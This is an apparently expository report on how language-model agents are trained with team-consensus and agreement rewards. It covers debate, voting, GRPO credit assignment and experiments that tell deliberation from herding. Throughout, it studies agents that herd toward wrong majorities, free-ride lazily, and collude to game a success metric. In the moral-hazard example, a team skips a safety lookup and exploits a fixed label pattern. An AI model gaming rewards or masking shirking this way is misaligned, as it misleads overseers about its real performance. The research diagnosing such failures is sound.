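# Team-consensus rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning of language models

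## How teams of language models answer questions and how they are trained

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers often put the same question to several copies of a model, or to several different models, and combine the results. Each participant in such a group is called an agent. Researchers have also begun to train these groups together with a team-consensus reward, which depends on the group's joint answer or on how much its members agree. Such a reward might teach agents to weigh one another's arguments, but it might also teach them to go along with the others or leave the work to them.

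### A debate between three agents

Much of the work on such teams uses multi-agent debate, a procedure that goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. With three agents it runs like this:

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program collects the three responses and shows each agent the other two, with a request for an updated answer.
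3. Each agent writes a new response. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat.
4. The program counts the last answers, and the most common one becomes the team's answer.

In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), each agent's revision prompt for step 2 contains the original question, the agent's own first response as its earlier turn in the conversation, and then a message with the other two agents' responses and an instruction to use them as additional information. The message does not indicate which response is right.

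In notation, $N$ agents answer a question $x$. Agent $i$ gives the answer $a_{i,0}$ before reading anyone, and $a_{i,t}$ after its $t$-th revision. After $T$ rounds of revision the team's answer is

$$\hat a = \mathrm{Majority}(a_{1,T},\, a_{2,T},\, \dots,\, a_{N,T}).$$

With $T=0$, the agents vote without debating. Papers differ in how they count rounds and when they end the debate. Some count the separate answers as a round, so their "two rounds" means $T=1$. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an odd number of agents, ends the debate as soon as more than half of them agree, and draws one of the final candidates at random if the last round has no majority.

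Du and colleagues give an example in which two agents count the gems in a chest. It holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly finds 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. The other misreads the problem and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent adopts the figure of 140 rubies but keeps a wrong formula for the emeralds and answers 560. One round later it writes that it agrees with the other agent and answers 595. Its first revision shows some engagement with the argument, but its last repeats the other agent's figures without any new arithmetic, so a reader cannot tell whether it changed its answer because of the reasoning or only because the other agent disagreed.

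Du and colleagues described their models as relatively "agreeable", even though the models had not been rewarded for agreeing with each other. They suggested that instruction tuning or training on human feedback might be the cause. Prompts that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Why voting can help

Suppose that three agents are each right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

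$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

The vote lifts accuracy from 70% to 78.4% without the agents sharing their reasoning. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that when independent voters choose between two possible answers and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. Three agents that are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 21.6% of the time.

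The gain from majority voting depends on the agents' errors being independent. Three perfectly correlated agents always give the same answer, so their majority stays at 70%. Copies of one model can be almost this correlated even when they answer separately, because the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose one model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always fails the rest. Both have the same individual accuracy, but a majority vote among three copies raises the first model's accuracy to 78.4% and leaves the second's at 70%.

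A standard formula from survey statistics turns the correlation $\rho$ between agents' errors into an effective number of independent voters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

However large the team, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured $\rho$ for 13 open-weight models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average was 0.78, so three copies of a model count for about 1.2 independent voters. Going from two agents to thirty raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and by no more than 1.3 points on any of the five benchmarks. Yet on GSM8K at least one of thirty agents answered correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for a single agent. Adding voters only makes the vote more certain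 to return the model's most probable answer to each question.

These figures probably understate what voting can do, because the prompts asked for the answer before the explanation. The two models that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a team of thirty. Still, different models also make correlated errors, as copies of one model do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence bears on another (whether it follows, for instance), and their votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

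Researchers disagree about whether debate improves on a vote. Du and colleagues, using three agents and two rounds of debate, reported accuracy on arithmetic problems of 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a majority vote and 81.8% for debate. On grade-school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the gap between voting and debate was about as large as the reported margins of error. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five agents on seven benchmarks and found that voting beat debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a plain vote 76.9%. On arithmetic the vote reached 99%, while five rounds of debate in which every agent read every other agent's responses ended at 67%.

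Choi and colleagues explain their result with an idealised model in which an agent's belief is a tally over the possible answers. In each round the agent adds the answers it has just read to the tally, then draws its next answer with probability proportional to the tally. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, its expected belief in the correct answer does not change, so debate brings no improvement on average and any gain comes from the vote. The model counts answers but leaves out the arguments for them, which is a large omission. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for each agent's own critique of what it reads. Expected belief in the correct answer then rises only if the critique favours that answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does. They propose training models to meet this condition.

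Fortuna and Bertalanič found large gains from revision on mathematics problems. After two revisions, five agents improved from 34.1% to 61.9% on GSM8K, and from 18.7% to 32.9% on GSM-Hard, a version of the same problems with larger numbers. On GSM8K, however, the improvement was almost the same with one peer (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). Much of it probably came from a second chance to reason, but this wasn't tested, because the experiment had no condition in which agents revised without reading a peer's response.

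### How a reward changes a language model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the response $y$ to the question $x$. Many different responses end in the same answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* that an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that end in it, and that a large enough vote among copies of the model would return the most probable answer.

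Training repeats three steps. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make responses with high rewards more probable. For mathematics questions, the program often only compares the final answer with a gold answer, which is the reference answer that counts as correct.

A reward of 1 means little without a comparison, since on an easy question every response earns it. The advantage of a response is how much better it scored than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes the baseline from the model's other responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, and many of the experiments on training teams use it or a variant. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

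$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If only the first of four responses is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The optimiser then makes every token of the first response more probable and every token of the other three less probable, including any sound steps they contain. To limit how far the policy moves, the method caps the effect of large changes in a token's probability and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

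If all four responses earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Liu and colleagues therefore discard such questions and sample others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes. If two of the four responses had been correct, each of those two would have received an advantage of only 1.

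In this calculation, only the reward depends on whether an answer is correct. If the program rewards an agent for matching the other agents instead of the gold answer, the same formula makes agreement more probable. Even with a correctness reward, training may do more to make a model's answers consistent than to expand the range of problems it can solve. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples, but not the share of problems on which at least one sample was right.

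### What changes when several agents learn together

Teams differ in whether their agents share weights. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same model for three agents, with different prompts to reason, divide the reasoning into segments and score the segments. Every agent's experience updates the same weights, so training one agent changes the others. Agents that share both weights and a prompt can differ only through random sampling and what they have read. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) instead describes a main agent and its sub-agents as distinct models on separate servers, each with its own updates. These agents can specialise, but each learns from less data.

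Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared the two arrangements using small trainable add-ons to a frozen base model instead of separate full models. In one of their teams, three voters answer independently and an aggregator reads their answers and gives the final one. On mathematics problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the untrained team scored 31.2%. Training one add-on for all roles raised the score to 46.5%, and training one for the voters and another for the aggregator raised it to 50.9%. The same model, trained alone and giving a single response, scored 49.9%. Zeng and colleagues ran each configuration only once and treat differences under two points as ties, so team training had no measurable advantage over ordinary training here. The aggregator had more or less learned to follow the majority. When two voters shared a wrong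 answer and the third was right, the separately trained aggregator sided with the third in 4 of 21 cases.

All roles in that experiment shared a single reward, given at the end for a correct final answer. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in training such systems. It creates the credit-assignment problem of working out which agent or step deserves credit for a shared result. Suppose a team debates the same question eight times and the majority answer is correct in five of the debates. GRPO gives every response in those five an advantage of about 0.77, including the responses of any agent who was wrong and was outvoted. In the other three debates, an agent who was right but was outvoted gets −1.29.

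The earlier numbers illustrate how weak the signal becomes. Suppose three independent agents vote, each right 70% of the time, and each receives a reward of 1 if the majority is correct. An agent that answers correctly is rewarded unless both others are wrong, so it is rewarded 91% of the time. An agent that answers wrongly is still rewarded if both others are right, which happens 49% of the time. Being right therefore raises an agent's expected reward by 0.42, which is the probability that the agent is pivotal, meaning that the other two split and its vote decides the result. When all three agents are right 95% of the time, the increase drops below 0.10. Each agent thus gains less from being right as the team improves, which is one of the conditions under which lazy agents, which contribute little to the result, might appear.

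Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, show that a shared reward, though a weak signal, on average pushes each agent toward improving the team's expected reward. Each agent's update is noisy because it also depends on chance variation in the other agents' outputs. Subtracting a baseline that ignores the agent's own output, such as an estimate of what the team would have earned without that agent, can reduce this noise without changing the average direction. In their experiments, where a router picked one agent's answer instead of holding a vote, such a signal sped up learning with nine agents but made no clear difference with three, the size of a typical debate. The choice of baseline also affects stability. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports unstable training when all agents share one mean and standard deviation, and the steadiest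 training when each agent has its own.

Debate makes it even harder to assign credit, because an agent's answer also affects what the others write next. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that training a single agent requires assigning credit to earlier steps, while training a team also requires dividing it among agents and the messages between them. An agent may find the right answer, convince another agent of it and then abandon it. A different agent may end with the right answer only because it copied. If the final majority is correct, a single reward at the end gives both the same credit.

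## What the team is paid for: a correct answer, agreement, or both

A developer can reward a team for a correct majority answer, reward each agent for its own answer, reward each agent for agreeing with the others, or combine these rewards. In the formulas below, $a_i$ is agent $i$'s final answer, $\hat a$ is the team's majority answer and $y^*$ is the gold answer. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

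### Four rewards

Individual correctness is the reward from ordinary single-model training. A program grades each agent on its own:

$$r_i^{\text{ind}} = \mathbf{1}[a_i = y^*].$$

This formula does not include the other agents' answers, but in a debate they can still affect the reward because agent $i$ reads them before choosing $a_i$. An agent that copies a correct answer receives the same reward as the agent that worked it out.

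The team-answer reward gives every agent the same amount:

$$r^{\text{team}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat a = y^*].$$

In teams that don't vote, the last agent's answer takes the place of $\hat a$. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use the team-answer reward as a baseline for a team in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. ReMA, in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning, also rewards both agents for the final result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later examined it for lazy agents in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage without estimating individual contributions. According to the paper, few methods for language models do this, since most either train only a planner or estimate what each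 agent added.

Since all the agents in a debate earn the same amount, the trainer has to compare several debates about the same question.

The individual-correctness and team-answer rewards both require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Where there is no gold answer, a verifier (a program or model that judges an answer directly) can replace it. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a checker for formal mathematical proofs. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, using problems with gold answers, so the method still needs labels at an earlier stage.

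The MAPoRL reward lies between individual correctness and a team reward. For an answer in an early round, an agent receives a weighted average of the verifier's scores for that answer and for all agents' later answers. In the last round, it receives only the score for its own answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists MAPoRL under shared team rewards, which is a little too simple, since two agents in the same debate can receive different rewards.

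An agreement reward puts the majority answer where the gold answer was:

$$r_i^{\text{agr}} = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

A program can compute the majority-vote reward from the answers alone, without a gold answer or a verifier. The method's main attraction is that any question can then be used for training, even one that nobody has solved. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, point out that labels are expensive and become scarcer as models approach the limit of what people can reliably check. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which includes the majority-vote reward among its baselines, notes the drawback that it reinforces agreement whether or not the agreed answer is correct.

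The accuracy lost by training without labels depends on which models vote on the answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares three kinds of target answer for training a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and was then fine-tuned on those whose answer matched the target. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, gold answers raised accuracy by 5.5 points, the consensus of other models by 4.5, and the model's own majority answer by 1.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the experiment did not use reinforcement learning, so the ranking is more useful than the exact gaps.

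Published agreement rewards also differ in where the majority answer comes from. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's responses for matching the majority among its own samples. Samanta and colleagues use the majority at the end of a debate, and Yang and colleagues use the majority from a different model that is learning at the same time.

A mixed reward is a weighted sum of a correctness reward and an agreement reward. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on agreement, one version is

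$$r_i^{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a = y^*] + w\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

The correctness reward can also depend on the agent's own answer, $\mathbf{1}[a_i = y^*]$. *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward based on the team's answer with bonuses for keeping the same answer, agreeing with the others and reaching a confident final vote.

There is no established way to choose $w$. The survey covers many kinds of combined reward, and developers had set the weights by hand in every one it reviewed. The weights can also change during training. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the agent teams of its model Kimi K2.5 with bonuses for working in parallel and for finishing subtasks, and reduced both bonuses to zero during training. A developer could phase out $w$ in the same way, although Moonshot's bonuses did not reward agreement.

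### Three agents answer A, A and B

The table gives the rewards for a debate that ends with the answers A, A and B. Each cell lists the rewards of agents 1, 2 and 3 in order. The mixed reward is the version above with $w = 0.5$.

| Reward | Gold answer is A | Gold answer is B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual correctness | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Team-answer | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Agreement | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
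| Mixed | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

When the gold answer is A, the team-answer reward gives agent 3 a full point for a wrong answer, because the other two outvoted it. When the gold answer is B, only agent 3 is right, but it receives nothing.

The agreement row is the same in both columns, so it matches individual correctness when the majority is right and reverses it when the majority is wrong. If the three answers are sampled from one model and GRPO compares them with one another, their advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 in both cases. The update therefore discourages the lone answer B twice as strongly as it encourages each A answer, even when B is correct.

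Under the mixed reward, the two wrong agents in the right-hand column still earn 0.5 each, while Agent 3, which is right, earns nothing. Agent 3 would gain 0.5 by switching to A, whichever answer is correct. If individual correctness replaced the team-answer term, all three agents would earn 0.5 when the gold answer is B. With $w$ larger than 0.5, the two wrong agents would earn more than Agent 3.

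Agreement can also be scored for the whole team. Tang and colleagues count the pairs of agents that disagree and include the same result in every agent's reward. If three agents answer A, A and B, two of the three pairs disagree, so a single dissenter lowers the agreement score for everyone.

### The pivotal agent

Agents 1 and 2 are both pivotal in this vote, because B would win if either of them switched. Agent 3 cannot change the outcome, since A has two votes whatever agent 3 answers.

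More generally, if a question has two possible answers and two agents are each right with probability $p$, independently, they split and leave the decision to a third with probability

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This gives the earlier figure of 0.42 at $p = 0.7$, and 0.32 at $p = 0.8$. In the other 68% of votes at $p = 0.8$, the third agent receives the same team-answer reward whether it is right or wrong. In a team of five, an agent decides the vote only if the other four split evenly, and the probability falls to $6p^2(1-p)^2$, or 0.15. Correlated errors also make splits less likely. If two agents' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the two split with probability $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$. At the average correlation of 0.78 that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured among copies of a model, the third agent would decide only 7% of votes.

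When a question has more than two possible answers, two agents can give different wrong answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Suppose this rate applies to the team, errors are otherwise independent, and a random draw settles three-way ties. A right answer from the third agent then raises the team's chance of success by 0.28 instead of 0.32, because the team can sometimes win the draw even when the third agent is wrong.

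The two-answer case also shows how much an agent gains from being right under the other rewards, if it answers without reading its peers. Individual correctness always gives it 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. Under the agreement reward, a right answer matches the majority unless both other agents are wrong, and a wrong answer matches it unless both are right. The gain is

$$[1-(1-p)^2] - [1-p^2] = 2p - 1.$$

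| Expected gain from being right | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Individual correctness | 1 | 1 |
| Team-answer | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Agreement | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Mixed, $w = 0.5$ | 0.46 | 0.01 |

When the other agents usually get a question right, the agreement reward gives an agent a stronger incentive to answer correctly than the team-answer reward does. On questions they usually get wrong, the agreement reward penalises a correct answer, and the mixed reward gives almost no incentive to answer correctly. The team-answer reward is often a weak incentive, but in this setting it never favours a wrong answer.

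Agents can still learn when the incentive is weak. *Avalon-M1* cites experiments with the video game StarCraft in which agents that shared parameters and were trained only on the team's reward did as well as agents whose training estimated individual contributions. In a hide-and-seek game, agents with a shared policy and a team reward developed a division of labour. However, the agents in both games moved around simulated worlds and did not vote on answers.

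*Learning to Deliberate* (Yang and Thomason, 2025) builds the idea of the pivotal agent into the reward. An agent earns the change in its own correctness after each step, plus the difference its input makes to the correctness of the group's decision. In the example, removing agent 3 leaves A and A, so its contribution to the group is zero whichever answer is correct. It no longer earns a point for being wrong in a team that is right. Removing agent 1 leaves a tie between A and B. If a random draw settles the tie, agent 1's expected contribution is +0.5 when A is correct and −0.5 when B is correct. An agent that is right but outvoted still gets no credit for its effect on the group, but it can earn the other part of the reward by correcting its own answer.

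### Telling herding, laziness and collusion apart

Three failures recur in discussions of these rewards and can look similar in a debate transcript. Researchers can usually distinguish them with an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

Herding means adopting an answer because others hold it, regardless of their reasons. To test for it, an experimenter keeps the arguments the same and changes the number of agents that support them. An agent is herding if it rejects a flawed solution from one peer but accepts it when four peers repeat it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) cites earlier work in which conformity grew with the size of the majority. In its own experiments, peers who agreed on a wrong answer were better at misleading a model that was right than peers who agreed on a right answer were at correcting one that was wrong.

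Some response to numbers is reasonable. Suppose an agent and its two peers are each right 70% of the time, independently, and both peers contradict it on a question with two possible answers. The peers are right with probability

$$\frac{0.7^2 \times 0.3}{0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.3^2 \times 0.7} = 0.7,$$

so the agent should switch if it knows nothing else, even under a reward for individual correctness. When the peers are copies of one model, however, their errors are far from independent, and an agent that gives the second supporter much weight is making a mistake.

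For laziness, the experimenter removes the agent's contribution and checks whether the result changes. Li and colleagues write this as

$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\neg i},$$

where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the reward of the full team and $R_{\neg i}$ is its reward without agent $i$. A positive difference means that the agent helped, zero that it was redundant, and a negative difference that it did harm. To test the Thinker in their team, they have the Solver answer from the question alone. They cannot test the Solver in this way, because without it there is no answer to grade.

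Removing an agent to see whether the team's vote changes can mislead on a single question. If all three members of a team answer A, removing any one leaves the vote unchanged, though all three may have worked through the question carefully. The test is informative only over many questions, especially ones on which the other agents disagree or fail.

It also leaves open why an agent contributes so little. An agent is free-riding only if it leaves the effort to others because they share the reward and effort has a downside for it. *Avalon-M1* describes one such downside in the training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which adds a penalty for delay to the team's reward. To find out whether an agent is free-riding, a developer could retrain the team without the penalty and see whether the agent contributes more.

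Tacit collusion means that the agents have settled, without arranging it, on a joint behaviour that earns reward but does not serve the task. With an agreement reward, a natural way to check for this is to keep a set of gold answers out of training and use them to measure accuracy. If agreement rises and accuracy does not, the agents are earning their reward by some means other than solving the problems. With a team-answer reward, the group has to produce the right answer but may do so in a way the designer did not intend. The designer can check for this by changing a detail that should not matter and seeing whether the group still succeeds.

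*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which one agent can either keep a small reward or give it up to look up a hidden safety fact that another agent needs. A program that rewrites prompts, without changing any weights, raised the success rate of a team using the model Muse from 22.2% to 100%, while use of the lookup fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Instead of using the lookup, the team had come to rely on a fixed correspondence between ranks and labels. When the experimenters changed this correspondence but kept the same prompts, success dropped to 12.5% and then to zero. The success rate alone would have suggested that the team had learned to share information as intended.

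In ReMA, the reasoning agent's behaviour looked like both herding and laziness. Zhang and colleagues found that it often did little more than copy or summarise what the planning agent had written, which could be deference to the planner's answer or a low-effort way to fill a turn. They hid individual steps from the model and measured how much the next step changed. The reasoning agent's steps mattered much less after training than before, so the agent had become lazy. That measurement does not rule out herding, because an agent that merely repeats its partner would also have little influence. But the reasoning agent also often left intermediate steps blank, which laziness explains and herding does not, since a blank step adopts nobody's answer.

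## How to tell deliberation from herding

Suppose a debate starts with the answers A, A and B and ends with all three agents answering A. The third agent may have switched because it read a better argument and found its mistake, because the other two disagreed with it, or because it would have answered A on a second attempt even without reading their answers. Agreement rises in all three cases, but deliberation requires that the content of the arguments move agents toward correct answers.

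### Counting changes in both directions

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) classifies each debate by whether the majority was right before and after it. Its example is a team of three copies of GLM-4.6 answering 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

| | Majority right after debate | Majority wrong after debate |
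|---|---|---|
| Majority right before | 146 | 6 |
| Majority wrong before | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only slightly during the debate, from 76.0% to 75.5%, but six majorities changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. The paper calls the six losses "collapses". This report calls them "lost majorities" to avoid confusion with the collapse of a policy onto one answer during training.

The same count works for single agents, and MAPoRL reports counts of this kind for trained ones. The rates need care, because right-to-wrong changes are a share of the agents that start right and wrong-to-right changes are a share of those that start wrong. If 80% of agents start right, losing 5% of the right answers cancels the gain from correcting 20% of the wrong ones. With a loss rate $v$ and a recovery rate $r$, accuracy stops rising at

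$$a = \frac{r}{r+v},$$

so a recovery rate above the loss rate does not guarantee a gain.

Even a change from a wrong answer to a right one can be herding, if the agent moved only because most of its peers were right. The counts therefore have to be split by whether the majority was right. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) lists similar signs of a good debate: agents adopt a correct answer that only a minority holds, and they change position because an argument is valid, not because its supporters are confident or numerous. In the paper's logic puzzles, majority pressure made agents less likely to correct errors independently.

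In this invented example, an agent disagrees with two peers on 200 questions. Both peers are right on 150 of them, and the agent is right on the other 50.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adopts the peers' right answer | 90 of 150 (60%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| Agent adopts the peers' wrong answer | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Agent is right at the end | 120 of 200 (60%) | 145 of 200 (72.5%) |

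The agent's accuracy rises by 12.5 points, but it now gives up a right answer twice as often. The gap between how often it follows right peers and how often it follows wrong ones has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so it has become worse at telling them apart. An agent that always copied its peers, without reading their reasoning, would score 75%. If the peers keep their answers, the team's vote does not improve, because they already hold two of the three votes.

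Choi and colleagues found a case in which herding raised accuracy. In one variant of their debates, each agent had a 30% chance of copying the majority answer from the previous round, which is herding by design. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, this rule raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 73.3% to 76.3%. It helped because it pulled the agents back toward their original vote, which scored 76.9% on its own.

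### Taking away the arguments, then the peers

Controls can show what caused an agent to change its answer. In the simplest control, the agent sees only its own earlier response and a request to reconsider. In a second control, it also sees its peers' answers but not their reasoning. Any additional changes come from those answers and the number of agents that gave them. Any further difference in a full debate comes from the peers' written reasoning.

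*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Researchers who used the neutral wording for the control and the stronger wording for the debate would mistake the effect of the wording for peer influence.

An experimenter can also write the peers' responses, for example by making all of them support the same wrong answer. In a variant of this test, Li, Liu and Yuen present a counterargument to the model's answer, either on its own or as the shared view of two other agents, and measure whether adding the supporters causes more changes. On a common set of 188 questions, this effect was positive in 21 of 22 models. Across 14 models, however, its size had almost no relation to how often teams lost a correct majority (a rank correlation of 0.02). A model's overall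 tendency to change its answer under such prompts had a correlation of 0.86 with these losses. The losses may therefore have more to do with a general readiness to revise than with deference to the number of supporters, although initial accuracy predicted them nearly as well, with weaker models losing more correct majorities.

Finally, one can measure how often unanimous teams are right. Suppose that before training, 60 of 100 teams are unanimous and 54 of those are right, while after training, 90 are unanimous and 72 of those are right. More teams now agree on the right answer, but the accuracy of unanimous answers has fallen from 90% to 80%. Some decline is natural because teams agree on easy questions first, so the fairest comparison uses questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

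### How often untrained agents follow their peers

Untrained models already change their answers a great deal, so the effect of a team-consensus reward can only be judged against that baseline. Hao and colleagues ran all three versions of the experiment with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and only those went to a second round. The first two columns below cover 1,040 questions with disagreement, and the last covers all 4,900.

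| | Agents that changed answer | Accuracy of single agents | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Rethinking alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Of the 9.0-point improvement in single agents' accuracy, 5.3 points came from rethinking alone, without input from peers. Seeing peers' bare answers added 2.3 points, and seeing their reasoning added another 1.4. The majority vote was no more accurate after full debate than after rethinking alone, because debate corrected 107 wrong majorities but made 107 correct ones wrong. Debate also used 57% more tokens.

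Hao and colleagues then looked at the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. When the agent saw its peers' answers without their reasoning, it adopted one of them in 29.3% of these cases. This rate is close to a direct measurement of herding because the agent had no arguments to evaluate. It is probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4o's answers also vary by chance. On another benchmark, two responses to the same prompt disagreed 22.4% of the time. Of the 960 adoptions, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

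Hao and colleagues compared agents that started right with agents that started wrong but had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, they adopted a correct answer 33.1% of the time and abandoned one 24.4% of the time. When they also saw the reasoning, the figures rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, from 8.8 points to 8.3, so reading the reasoning made agents more willing to switch but no better at judging when to do so.

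The number of correct peers had a far larger effect. When Hao and colleagues constructed four peers' answers, accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Reasons can also mislead an agent. In another test, a single invented peer gave a wrong answer to questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to sway on them. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4% of the time and the same answer with a plausible false explanation 87.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 20.0% to 37.2%, and Qwen3-Plus from 23.4% to 54.4%. An agent that falls for a false argument is responding to reasons rather than herding, so a test for herding alone would miss that it is deliberating poorly.

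### Agreement without better answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, include the control missing from their experiment on team size. Each team consisted of ten copies of a language model, which answered a question and then revised their answers twice. Before each revision, the copies saw either their nine peers' responses or only their own previous answer. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult university-level questions. Agreement is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

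| Benchmark and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: alone | Agreement: debate | Agreement: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
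| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Debate never beat rethinking alone, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. In the four comparisons with Qwen and Llama, agreement rose by 8 to 21 points without any gain in accuracy. For the Qwen team on GSM-Hard, even reading solutions to unrelated problems gave better results (63.2%) than reading solutions to the problem being solved.

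Qwen agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 73.4% of the time on GSM-Hard and 85.5% on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna go too far in treating these figures as a rate of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing to please. They report no matching figure for agents that rethought the problem alone, many of which would have reached the same answer. When each agent saw two peers instead of nine, the rates fell only to 69.4% and 77.2%, so most of the effect, whatever its cause, would already appear in a team of three.

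Ministral's result on GSM-Hard shows that debate can do harm without herding. Its agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time, but they adopted the majority answer only 26.5% of the time, and agreement fell. The peers' text seems to have derailed them. A 350-token limit on responses may have contributed, since it had stopped Ministral from answering in the required format in pilot runs on MMLU-Hard.

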